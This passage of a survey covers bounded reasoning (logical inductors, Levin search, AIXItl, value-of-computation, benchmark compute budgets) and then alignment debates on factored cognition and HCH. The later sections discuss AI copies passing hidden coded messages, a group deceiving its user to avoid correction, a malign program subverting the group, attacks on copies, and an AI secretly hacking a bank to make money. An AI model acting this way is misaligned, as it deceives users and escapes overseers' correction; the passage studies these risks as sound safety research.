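A logical inductor also learns to expect that its later probabilities will be better than its present ones. Suppose a sentence's price is 30 cents today, and the inductor sees a one-in-four chance that the price will later be 90 cents and a three-in-four chance that it will be 10 cents. The expected later price is 30 cents, the same as today's. If today's price were 50 cents, a trader could sell now and expect to buy back for less.

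Roughly, the self-trust theorem states that

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

with an error that shrinks to zero. Even if φ has a probability of 30% today, its probability *given* that the reasoner will later be more than 90% sure of it is at least about 90%. The later day can be as distant as day 2ⁿ, which for n = 20 is day 1,048,576.

This is close to what an agent with limited time needs to defer to longer deliberation, but the agent still can't use it to work out what the deliberation will conclude. The trust is also easier to justify here than in Carlsmith's example of galaxy Joe, because the later prices respond to theorems, while nothing similar constrains how a person's values change.

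### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees describe what happens eventually. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days never gives a trader unlimited gains. In the slow-program example, the prover settles only seven sentences in the first million days, so a trader betting on the pattern has few chances to profit in that time.

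It is also impossible to calculate, for every provable sentence, how long to wait before its price comes within a given distance of $1. A program that could do this could be used to decide which sentences are provable, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays some distance below $1. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can decide this.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test one set of prices, it checks every combination of true and false for the sentences that traders want to trade. With 30 sentences, there are over a billion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal" and say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. The algorithm also doesn't choose which question to think about next.

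If no efficient trader can detect a pattern, the prices won't predict each case before the prover settles it. For example, if the last digit of the result after a million squarings looks random to every efficient trader, the prices will reflect only how often each digit occurs. Prediction therefore doesn't remove the need to do the steps in order. Prediction also needs settled answers to learn from, which a prover supplies for mathematics but nobody supplies for ethics.

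Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show why some of these limits are hard to avoid. They require that a computer be able to calculate the probabilities assigned to sentences of arithmetic. If every true sentence must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because such a formula would also define truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Requiring probability 1 only for provable sentences makes the probabilities definable, but still not computable. Logical induction is consistent with this result, because a computer can calculate each day's prices but not the final probabilities they approach.

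### Later uses of the idea

*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies logical induction to programs that decide whether to cooperate with each other. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that its opponent will cooperate. If the budget runs out before it finds a proof, the search gives no estimate of how likely cooperation is. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the search is still running.

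*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models with bets. Earlier researchers had calculated Dutch books against language models to measure their inconsistency. The new method makes finding inconsistencies part of training, using a class of bettors with limited power and an opponent that learns. This is much more practical than listing every possible trader. However, consistency alone doesn't make a model accurate. A model that assigns 1% probability to a true claim and 99% to its negation is consistent but badly wrong. In logical induction, traders could profit from that error once the prover published the claim.

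### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin's universal search produces an answer instead of a probability. Marcus Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two programs that might solve a problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

Levin search does this with all possible programs. A program of l bits gets a share 1/2ˡ of the computing time, and the search checks each output until one is correct. If the best program has l bits and takes time T, the search takes about

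2ˡ × T.

The method therefore solves every problem of this kind as quickly as the best program for it, up to a factor that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Hutter explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that it works only if checking an answer is fast. It could look for the factors of 8,051, but not for the best policy when nobody can recognise the right answer.

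The constant factor can be enormous. If the best program has 20 bits and takes one second, the search takes about 12 days. With 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, it takes 4 × 10²² years. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin acknowledges that this notion of an optimal algorithm ignores constant factors. He suggests that people must have fairly efficient and general methods of guessing built in.

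Hutter's algorithm removes both the factor of 2ˡ and the need to check answers. It starts from a program that defines the problem and searches for proofs that some faster program always gives the same output. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the algorithm's running time as 5 times that of the fastest program, before counting the search for proofs. That search adds a fixed amount of time, which Jürgen Schmidhuber warns may again be huge in *The New AI*. If the starting program simulated a year of someone's thinking and had no provably faster equivalent, the algorithm could take five years or more.

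### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXI is a model of an agent with unlimited computation that acts in an unknown environment and receives rewards. It considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* defines a limited version, AIXItl, which competes only with agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps per action.

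AIXItl first searches all possible proofs up to a fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. Before each action, it runs all of these programs that meet the limits. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a program could get its action chosen every time by outputting an enormous estimate.

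By this measure, AIXItl is at least as good as any agent that has such a proof and runs within the same limits. The proof requirement excludes many agents that might do well in practice, including those with excellent judgement but no short proof of their reliability. An agent that can justify only a low estimate of its reward may also lose to a worse agent that can justify a higher one.

AIXItl also uses far more computation than the agents it competes with. It takes about 2ˡ × t steps per action, where l is the maximum length of an agent's program in bits and t is the number of steps each agent can take per action. If each agent has fifteen minutes and a program of at most 20 bits, which can do hardly anything useful, AIXItl needs about 30 years for one action.

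### Why none of them matches an unbounded agent

| Model | What it eventually equals or nearly equals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inductor | Any polynomial-time method of finding errors in its prices | No computable limit on the wait |
| Levin search | The fastest program for a problem with checkable answers | A factor of 2ˡ |
| Hutter's algorithm | The fastest program that provably solves the problem | The search for proofs |
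| AIXItl | Any agent within limits l and t that can prove its estimates are sound | A factor of 2ˡ for every action |

The competitors in the middle column are all limited too. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems have no fast solution, so a search that nearly matches the best program is still slow on them. AIXItl competes with agents limited to t steps per action, while AIXI has no such limit. A logical inductor's beliefs about every theorem do approach those of a reasoner with unlimited time, but on any given day the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has given nonzero probability to only finitely many sentences.

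## Deciding how long to think and about what

Logical inductors and Levin search follow schedules that don't depend on how the answer will be used or what is lost by waiting. An agent with fifteen minutes has to consider both. Some questions are worth all fifteen minutes and others only ten seconds, and most have several parts that have to share the time.

### Good enough, or best after costs

Traditional economics assumes an "economic man" who knows his options well and can calculate which is best. The economist Herbert Simon questioned this in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) because real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. His alternative, *satisficing*, is to set an aspiration level and stop at the first option that meets it. For example, someone selling a house might take the first offer of at least $300,000, without estimating what later buyers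 would pay.

Satisficing takes little computation, but the result depends on the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, say that researchers calculated the best level for certain problems but developed no general theory of how to design a limited agent.

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. Type I rationality maximizes expected utility while ignoring the time and effort that thinking takes. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

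### What a piece of thinking is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made Good's idea precise. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out their definition of the value of a computation. It is the expected improvement in a decision from doing that computation and then continuing to think in the best way, minus a penalty for all that thinking. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

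Suppose an agent has to choose between two contracts. Contract A is worth exactly 10, in thousands of dollars. The value of contract B follows a bell curve with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4, and an hour of thinking would reveal it exactly. Without thinking, the agent takes A and gets 10. With thinking, it takes whichever is better, so before costs it gains

E[max(10, B)] − 10 = 4 × [φ(0.25) − 0.25 × (1 − Φ(0.25))] ≈ 1.15.

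Here 0.25 is the gap between the two contracts divided by the standard deviation, φ(0.25) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(0.25) is the area to the right of it. B turns out better than A about 40% of the time, and in those cases it is better by 2.85 on average. The hour is worth spending if it costs less than 1.15, or $1,150.

Thinking has this value only because it might change the decision. If B's standard deviation were 1, B would rarely beat A, and the hour would be worth only 0.08. If the hour gave the agent only a rough idea of B, so that its estimate typically moved by 2 instead of 4, the hour would be worth 0.40. Thinking about A would be worth nothing, because the agent already knows A's value.

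*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves a limit on how much thinking is worth doing before a choice. If each computation costs c, the best policy performs on average at most V/c computations, where V is what the agent would gain from learning everything relevant. For the two contracts, where each step costs 0.05, the limit is about 23 steps.

A single decision can take much longer than the average. Hay and colleagues give the example of choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. The agent can simulate the uncertain option. With a suitable time penalty per simulation, it should continue until successes and failures differ by two. On average, 4 in 9 pairs of simulations contain one success and one failure, which puts the agent back where it started. (Hay and colleagues give 1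 in 3, apparently a slip.) An unlucky agent may therefore use more time than the decision was worth, even though it was right to continue at every step, because stopping would not have recovered the time already used.

What an agent should think about also depends on the alternatives. In another of their examples, the agent chooses among three options. A risky one is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a steadier one is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent already knows the value of the third. Finding out the value of either uncertain option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should investigate the risky one first, because the steadier one beats the known one whichever value it has. If the known option is worth 1, the agent should start with the steadier one, because it might now be worse than the known one. So an agent can't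 give each question a fixed score and always think about the one that scores highest.

Many game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate with rules designed for slot machines, where every pull of a bad machine loses money. Hay and colleagues object that simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The rules therefore give too few simulations to moves that look poor but might be excellent, and they don't include a way to decide when to stop.

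### Why judging one step at a time stops too early

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. Programs therefore often use a *myopic* rule, which values each computation as if it were the last and stops when none is worth the time it takes.

Suppose A is again worth 10, while B is worth 16 if two independent conditions both hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and each check subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total. B is worth 4 on average. If the first check succeeds, B's expected value rises to 8, which is still less than 10. One check can't change the decision, so an agent following the myopic rule stops immediately and takes A. If an agent is prepared to make both checks, there is a one in four chance it will find that both conditions hold. It then gains 6 by choosing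 B over A, so the average gain is 1.5. It needs the second check only half the time, so the checks reduce its total by 0.75 on average. Its expected net gain over the myopic rule is therefore 0.75.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule would continue, the best policy would too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. Similar short-sightedness may explain why the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on ideas so early, though their study can't show this.

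One improvement is to consider any number of further computations about a single option, which is enough to find the two checks on B. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018), a later version of the 2017 paper, presents another. The value of the information is at least its one-step value and at most the value of knowing everything. For the first check on B, these limits are 0 and 1.5, before deducting anything for the computation itself. The method learns from experience how to use such limits to choose computations.

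### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent doesn't have to evaluate every step if it knows how its answers usually improve with time. An *anytime algorithm* can give an answer whenever it is interrupted, and the answer tends to improve the longer it runs. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to control these algorithms in areas such as real-time diagnosis and mobile robots, where computing the best answer would take too long or cost too much.

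A *performance profile* gives the expected quality q(t) of the answer after time t. If each minute costs c, the agent should choose t to make q(t) − ct as large as possible. When every minute adds less than the one before, this means stopping once the next minute would add less than c. Take the profile

q(t) = 100 × (1 − e^(−t/5)),

with t in minutes. If a minute costs 2 points, the agent should stop after about 11.5 minutes, when the quality is 90. If a minute costs half a point, the best stopping time is 18.4 minutes, so an agent limited to fifteen should use all of them.

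This stopping rule doesn't work when progress comes in jumps. Someone looking for a proof may have nothing after 14 minutes and finish in the fifteenth. A profile also describes average progress, so the agent may be ahead or behind on a particular question. It can find out by checking its answer, but that takes time too. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) describes how to monitor an algorithm while accounting for how much its progress varies, how well the quality of the current answer can be estimated and how much time the monitoring takes.

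An agent with several modules also has to divide its time among them. Suppose an adviser spends x minutes gathering facts and y minutes weighing them, and the quality of the advice is 6√x + 3√y. With 15 minutes in total, the adviser does best by spending 12 minutes gathering facts and 3 weighing them, because a little more time would then help equally on either task. This gives a quality of 26.0, compared with 24.6 for equal shares.

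Modules often depend on each other, as when a robot plans a route on a map that another module is still drawing. Russell and Subramanian cite a proof that if the modules form a tree, and each uses the output of only a few others, an algorithm can find the best division of time among them in a number of steps proportional to the number of modules. A copy in Ought's tree must similarly divide its budget of calls among sub-questions, but it has no performance profiles for questions nobody has asked before.

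### Deciding how to decide

Deciding how long to think also takes time. An agent that spends ten of its fifteen minutes planning how to use them has five left, and deciding whether to plan for that long might have taken another minute. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than answering the original question. No real program can meet a standard that requires the best deliberation every time and doesn't count the time spent choosing it.

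Their solution is to compare whole programs instead of single decisions. Let V(l, M, E) be how well program l does on average running on machine M in a set of environments E. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher V. For example, the number of different programs that fit on a computer with eight megabytes of memory is 2 to the power of about 67 million, and at least one of them must get the best results at tournament chess. A program that searched every possible game to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

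This ends the regress because V already includes the time a program spends deciding what to think about. A program that estimates the value of every computation is bounded-optimal only if the estimates save more time than they take. A simple rule such as "compare three options, then choose" may do better.

Bounded optimality leaves the search for the program to a designer or a training process that has more time than the agent. For example, a developer could train a language model by rewarding it for correct answers and penalizing it for every token it writes. But the designer also has limits, and has to know roughly what situations the agent will meet. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs only for very simple agents, such as a machine that reads the address on a letter and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives.

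Suppose such a machine has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it knows it has eight seconds, it should use the seven-second method. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, the seven-second method has only a 30% chance of finishing, so its average quality is 0.21. Running the two-second method and then the five-second method averages 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

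Russell and Subramanian also describe a program for an agent that doesn't know its deadline. It runs the best one-minute method, then the best two-minute method, then the best four-minute method, and keeps doubling the time. If someone interrupts it just before the end of the fifteenth minute, the longest run it has completed is the four-minute one. After the first minute, the longest completed run is always at least a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, this program therefore does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadline.

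If an answer loses value at a steady rate as time passes and nobody interrupts, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, chosen to suit the rate at which the answer loses value. This makes Simon's rule of stopping at a good-enough answer part of an optimal design.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An AI agent can spend its whole budget on one long attempt, or it can erase its work and start again several times. If eight short attempts each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

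1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%.

A single attempt eight times as long is better only if it succeeds more often than eight short attempts combined. It may well do so on problems that need one long chain of steps, where every short attempt could fail.

The 83% figure assumes the attempts are independent and a checker can spot a success. If attempts succeed 40% of the time on half of the problems and never on the rest, the average is still 20%, but eight attempts solve only 49% of the problems. Without a checker, an answer picked at random from the eight is right 20% of the time, and a majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

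Real attempts often succeed on the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of an older model, GPT-5 Pro, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, including four that it solved both times. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, the expected overlap would have been less than one problem.

METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks that a program could score. The agents could divide their total time into many short attempts and keep the best result. With a couple of hours in total, the best agents scored higher than the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time and were ahead once the total reached a full working day. Newer models can make good use of much longer runs, so these results describe only the agents of 2024.

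Evaluators usually fix the number and length of attempts in advance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), models get four runs at each open mathematics problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. Fixed limits make models easier to compare, but an agent trying to solve the problems should use more computation on those where it is likely to help.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

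Shorter chains of thought are often more accurate, but that doesn't show that extra reasoning causes errors. Ma (2025), in *Do Androids Question Electric Sheep?*, varied the amount of reasoning directly. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered questions about tables, then reviewed its answer and revised it if it had doubts, for up to three rounds. Here are its scores with an ordinary prompt and with the reviews:

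| Task | Ordinary prompt | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | 58.0 | 54.6 |
| Looking up answers in a database table | 85.4 | 68.6 |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 74.6 | 52.1 |
| Checking scientific claims | 83.3 | 90.1 |

The two methods also used different prompts, so the reviews may not account for all of the difference. A fairer comparison comes from a later stage, in which Ma added guidelines against the model's bad habits and varied only the maximum number of rounds. On three of the tasks, scores were 0.8 to 3.5 points higher with a limit of one round than with a limit of three, while on the scientific claims they were 0.4 points lower. This evidence is weak because it comes from one older model in an exploratory study.

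One of the bad habits was revising answers that were already right. In Russell and Subramanian's model, a performance profile never falls, because the agent keeps the best answer it has found. An AI model that can't tell which of its answers is best may replace a good one with a worse one. Suppose the first answer is right 80% of the time, and each review spoils 10% of right answers and corrects 20% of wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 76% after one review and 71% after three, and eventually approaches 67%. Review is more likely to lower accuracy when the first answers are better, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

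### Epoch AI's Erdős runs

Formal mathematics avoids this problem because a computer can check every proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable proofs. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

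A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. All of Astra's failed attempts reached their spending limit before their time limit.

The limit was looser than Epoch had intended. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at an older model's rates (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded one that cost $405. But Astra could see its remaining budget and had paced itself by the wrong figure, so it might have worked differently with the correct one.

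Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Over all the attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run. On the five solved problems, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded, while all 172 of Epoch's attempts on 56 others failed. Because the chance of success differed so much between problems, most of the repeated attempts either solved a problem again or failed again. Solving a problem again sometimes produced a new argument. On a first look, the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct ones.

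Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so repeating the standard attempt might never have solved them. The larger budgets probably mattered at least as much as the extra attempts, but the results aren't enough to confirm this, because Epoch changed the budgets, the set-ups and the number of attempts without a fixed plan. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest systematically studying how the number of solutions grows with each.

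Making answers checkable also uses up the budget. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. In some of its failed attempts, Astra may have found a good argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean.

An agent that wants to solve as many problems as possible also has to decide when to give up on one. Suppose it can solve one problem in ten, and each attempt at such a problem succeeds a third of the time. A first attempt at any problem then has a 3.3% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the agent can solve the problem has fallen from 10% to 3.2%, and a fourth attempt has only a 1.1% chance of success, so the agent should try a new problem instead, if any are left.

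A problem that one system has repeatedly failed to solve may still be within reach of another. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra had not solved 12 of the 17, and at least five of those 12 must be among the 56 problems that it had tried repeatedly. OpenAI's proofs came from a different model, so they don't show whether Astra could have solved the same problems with a larger budget.

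## Whether the copies keep to the question and to their aims

An agent can divide a question among copies, budget their time well and still get an answer that none of the copies would have wanted. In much of the literature, an agent is *aligned* if it is trying to do what the person it works for wants. Christiano also uses *corrigible* for an agent that is honest with that person, volunteers useful information and leaves them in control. A group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible as a whole, and limiting each agent to a short run helps less than one might expect.

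### Are short runs a safety measure?

A powerful AI that stops after ten minutes has little time to form plans of its own, so short runs seem safe. In a forum exchange about factored cognition, one participant examined this idea with a thought experiment. Suppose somebody trains a model, with no safety precautions, to give the answer an average person might reach after ten minutes of thought. The operator can set the thinking time to any length, such as 1,000 days, and the computation grows in proportion. Is there any reason to split a question among many ten-minute runs instead of using one 1,000-day run?

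The reply was that the time limit is normally meant to reduce the human effort needed to produce training data. A billion examples of people thinking for ten minutes would take about 19,000 years of human thought, while a billion examples of 1,000 days would take 2.7 billion years. A run only has to be long enough that the person doesn't spend all of it reading and writing notes.

According to the same reply, the added safety comes from an honesty criterion. Training should produce runs that only try to answer the question they received, which rules out hiding coded messages in their answers. The criterion matters more than the time limit because a run that can pass coded messages can continue its own project in later runs. In another discussion, a participant compared an honest system to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so an inspector can follow the official paperwork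 to see what is happening. He added that training doesn't produce such honesty by default, because real employees tell the boss what the boss wants to hear and AI systems may learn to do the same.

The participants in the first exchange also disagreed about whether the 1,000-day setting would work. The person who had explained the time limit expected a long run to reach states of mind that never occurred in the ten-minute examples. A model that has learned to multiply small numbers can multiply large ones, since the steps are the same, but a model that has fitted a curve to some points may be badly wrong beyond them. The questioner answered that a model might simulate something like a brain in small steps, so that a long run would only add more of them. The model would also have learned from existing texts, some of which took a year to write. They agreed that the uncertainty is about how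 long a person has to think before further thinking is only more of the same kind.

### How well-meaning copies can produce a bad answer

In the comments on Wei Dai's forum post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano accepts that a giant organization of aligned agents can be unaligned. Yudkowsky also argued against assuming that such an organization would be aligned, in the critique that MIRI published.

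The simplest way for copies to stray from the question or their aims is to misunderstand a message. The discussion under Wei Dai's post contains a real example of such a misunderstanding. Christiano had written a short paragraph to show how a group could go wrong by asking two innocent-looking questions in a row. Two careful readers misunderstood it, and Wei Dai guessed that over 80% of readers had been confused. It took several rounds of questions to sort this out. Copies can't do the same if the one that wrote the message has stopped running, or if the reader doesn't notice the ambiguity.

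A message can also persuade its reader to pursue different aims, like the virus V in the equation for considered judgment. This can happen even if nobody wrote the message maliciously. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano expects that in a large enough group, some ideas will spread because they are good at spreading. Such ideas may eventually influence what the group does more than any member's intentions do.

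The paragraph that confused Christiano's readers was about a search that returns a harmful plan. One copy asks, "What does the user want?" and gets back a description V of the user's values. Another copy asks which behaviour is best according to V. Both answers may be correct, but V is only an approximation. The behaviour that scores highest on V may include hiding what the system is doing from the user, because a user who found out would correct the system and lower its score. The group would then deceive the user even though no copy intended to.

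Christiano recommends asking instead, "Given that V is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" A good answer may be to check with the user. Similarly, a copy deciding how to make toast should ask for the advantages and drawbacks of each method together, rather than only for the fastest method, so that the copies don't settle on a method before considering the harm it could do. He admits that he doesn't know exactly what instructions the copies would need.

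A search may also return a harmful program. Suppose the group looks for a program that predicts some data well, finds one that nobody understands, and runs it by having each copy carry out one step. If the program is pursuing a goal of its own, every copy that faithfully carries out its step helps it. Christiano argues that such a program has to work out how to subvert the group, and that the copies can discover this if they can divide up the task of understanding its calculations. One critic objected that if copies only carry out steps, their good intentions hardly matter. Safety then depends on the overall procedure, and designing a safe procedure seemed to him as hard as the original alignment problem.

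Finally, a bias too small to matter in one copy can matter when every copy has it. A comment on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, imagines something important that a person would say in about one in a hundred rounds of instructions. A model that always gives the person's most likely response will leave it out every time. This is a reasonable prediction for any single round, but a person with a 1% chance of saying it in each round has a 63% chance of saying it at least once in 100 rounds. The commenter anticipated the objection that a person who hadn't said it in 99 rounds would almost certainly say it in the last one, so training would register a large error there. That helps if one run handles all 100 rounds, but not if 100 separate copies handle one round each, because no copy has a record of what the others left out.

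### Reliability amplification

Christiano distinguishes failures that strike a copy at random from failures that some particular input causes. Like errors in a chain, random failures become more common when a group divides its work and one bad contribution can spoil the answer. *Reliability amplification* is his name for combining copies so that the group fails less often than one copy does. His procedure for a single decision has four steps:

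1. Three copies receive the same question and discuss it.
2. Each copy proposes an action.
3. Each copy votes for every proposal it approves of.
4. The system chooses at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that two or three are bad is about 0.03%, and the chance that exactly one is bad is about 2.9%. If the two good copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and the group fails about 1% of the time, the same as a single copy. If they can keep the bad proposal from winning nine times out of ten, the group's failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

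The vote therefore depends on whether good copies recognise each other's good proposals. Most decisions, unlike a step in the Towers of Hanoi, have many acceptable answers. Christiano gives the example of copies that choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers have no way to agree, the vote can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

A series of decisions is harder than a single one. When the group adopts one copy's first step, it commits itself to a plan that may be known only to that copy. If that copy fails later, the other two can't carry on, so the copies have to agree on a written plan that any of them could continue. The method also assumes roughly equal ability, because one brilliant and malicious member could outmanoeuvre two honest ones. This is a fair assumption for copies of a single agent. Discussing and criticizing proposals also takes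 up part of the copies' fifteen minutes, which leaves each less time to think about the question.

Reliability amplification thus makes the group less capable, while delegation makes it more capable and less reliable. Suppose delegation adds Δ′ to the group's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while voting subtracts Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating the two can improve both if

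Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if delegation adds 3 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, and voting removes 1 unit and makes them ten times as rare, each cycle gains 2 units without reducing reliability. If voting removes 4 units instead, each cycle loses 1 unit. Nobody has measured these quantities for real agents. Christiano thought the condition was quite plausible but by no means certain, and that if it didn't hold, cascading failures could make the whole approach unworkable.

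### Security amplification

Voting doesn't help against an argument that persuades every copy that reads it to abandon its aims. Christiano uses the term *attack* for a series of messages that stops an agent from cooperating. *Security amplification* means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

He proposes dividing an input until no part is complex enough to be an attack. Let a be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy. Suppose the group can break every question down into basic questions of complexity b, which nobody can split further. If b is less than a, the basic questions are all safe, and the group can handle a more complex input without any copy reading something dangerous. An attacker then needs a more complex message to corrupt the group than to corrupt one copy. Building a group out of such groups, and repeating this, should keep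 raising the complexity required until no attacker can find an attack.

This needs a definition of complexity. Christiano's first attempt imagines a well-meaning person who picks questions at random, sometimes by choosing a question and then taking one of its sub-questions. If µ(Q) is the chance that this produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

A sub-question is usually simpler than the question it came from if many other questions lead to it too. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up when someone asks about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 sub-questions, a sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent to count as simpler. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition of "simpler" and hoped someone would find a better one.

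He also estimated how well people could test whether simple questions are safe. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. He thought that people looking for dangerous questions might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by choosing questions at random. They could then feasibly test the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack on a careful person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

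Christiano proposed a version of strong HCH called *meta-execution*, designed so that no copy reads a whole input. Suppose a copy fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, it would instead receive a pointer to a sentence made up of pointers to words. A different copy looks at each word and answers questions about it, and other copies combine the answers into a meaning. The group can understand the sentence even though no copy has seen the phrase. The copies also vary their own wording at random, so an attacker can't easily trick one of them into writing the phrase.

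Arguments that are far more convincing than they should be are harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge them. Copies could judge such an argument in outline, by asking whether a conclusion of one kind follows from premises of another kind, without reading the actual statements. But some arguments might remain convincing at every level of abstraction, and Christiano wasn't sure that these should count as attacks.

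He afterward added a note that meta-execution can't work alone, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. Years later, a reader searched the forum where these ideas had appeared and found only one passing reference to either in the previous three years. When the reader asked why, another commenter replied that the approaches sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

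### What restricted readers can't do

Christiano still sees a need to restrict what copies read. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he doubts that HCH or debate would be universal if people responded to whatever input they received (an "open-ended human policy"), because he expects arbitrary complex inputs to make people behave badly. He imagines limiting people to a set of inputs small enough that they respond sensibly to all of them, but rich enough that a group can still reason about anything. Even then, he thinks a team might misbehave in unusual situations, although no member saw an unusual input.

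The restriction also keeps the copies from using knowledge that people can apply only when they see a lot of material at once. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples may need to read a whole sentence to translate it. If no copy is allowed to read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Under a tight enough restriction, the group may know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss as long as the group can learn what it needs from outside sources, such as books and experts.

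Wei Dai argues that the group would also lose the knowledge that makes it helpful. A person uses context to understand an ambiguous request, often without noticing the ambiguity, while a copy that sees only a fragment will take it too literally. What a user would object to is also hard to write down. In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would consider this wrong. Learning from outside experts raises the same dilemma, since the experts might be manipulated in long conversations, and short ones wouldn't bring out what they know.

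Christiano considers the bank example a failure of competence that a reasonably capable agent would avoid. It would show bad intentions only if the AI had hidden the theft *because* it expected the user to correct it. He hopes that an agent that reliably avoids such deliberate concealment will let people correct its other mistakes. The distinction is fair, but it helps little if the mistake is too large to correct. Another participant thought that copies with broad inputs might be competent but badly motivated, while copies with narrow inputs might be well motivated but incompetent. He was unsure whether any level of restriction in between would make the copies both competent and well motivated enough, and nobody in the discussion could show that one exists.

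One way around the problem is to rely less on each copy's judgement. In the extreme version, a team of safety researchers would write down 100 million questions meant to cover all human reasoning, and give each one a list of sub-questions and a short program for combining the answers. HCH could then run on this table without any people. In a less extreme version, hired workers would follow a manual that the team has tested. Any safety would come more from the team's preparation than from the workers' good intentions. The person who proposed these versions thought good intentions were not enough. A commenter objected that the researchers would then have to foresee every important mistake in reasoning, and that avoiding this had been one attraction of learning from people.

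### Compared with one long run

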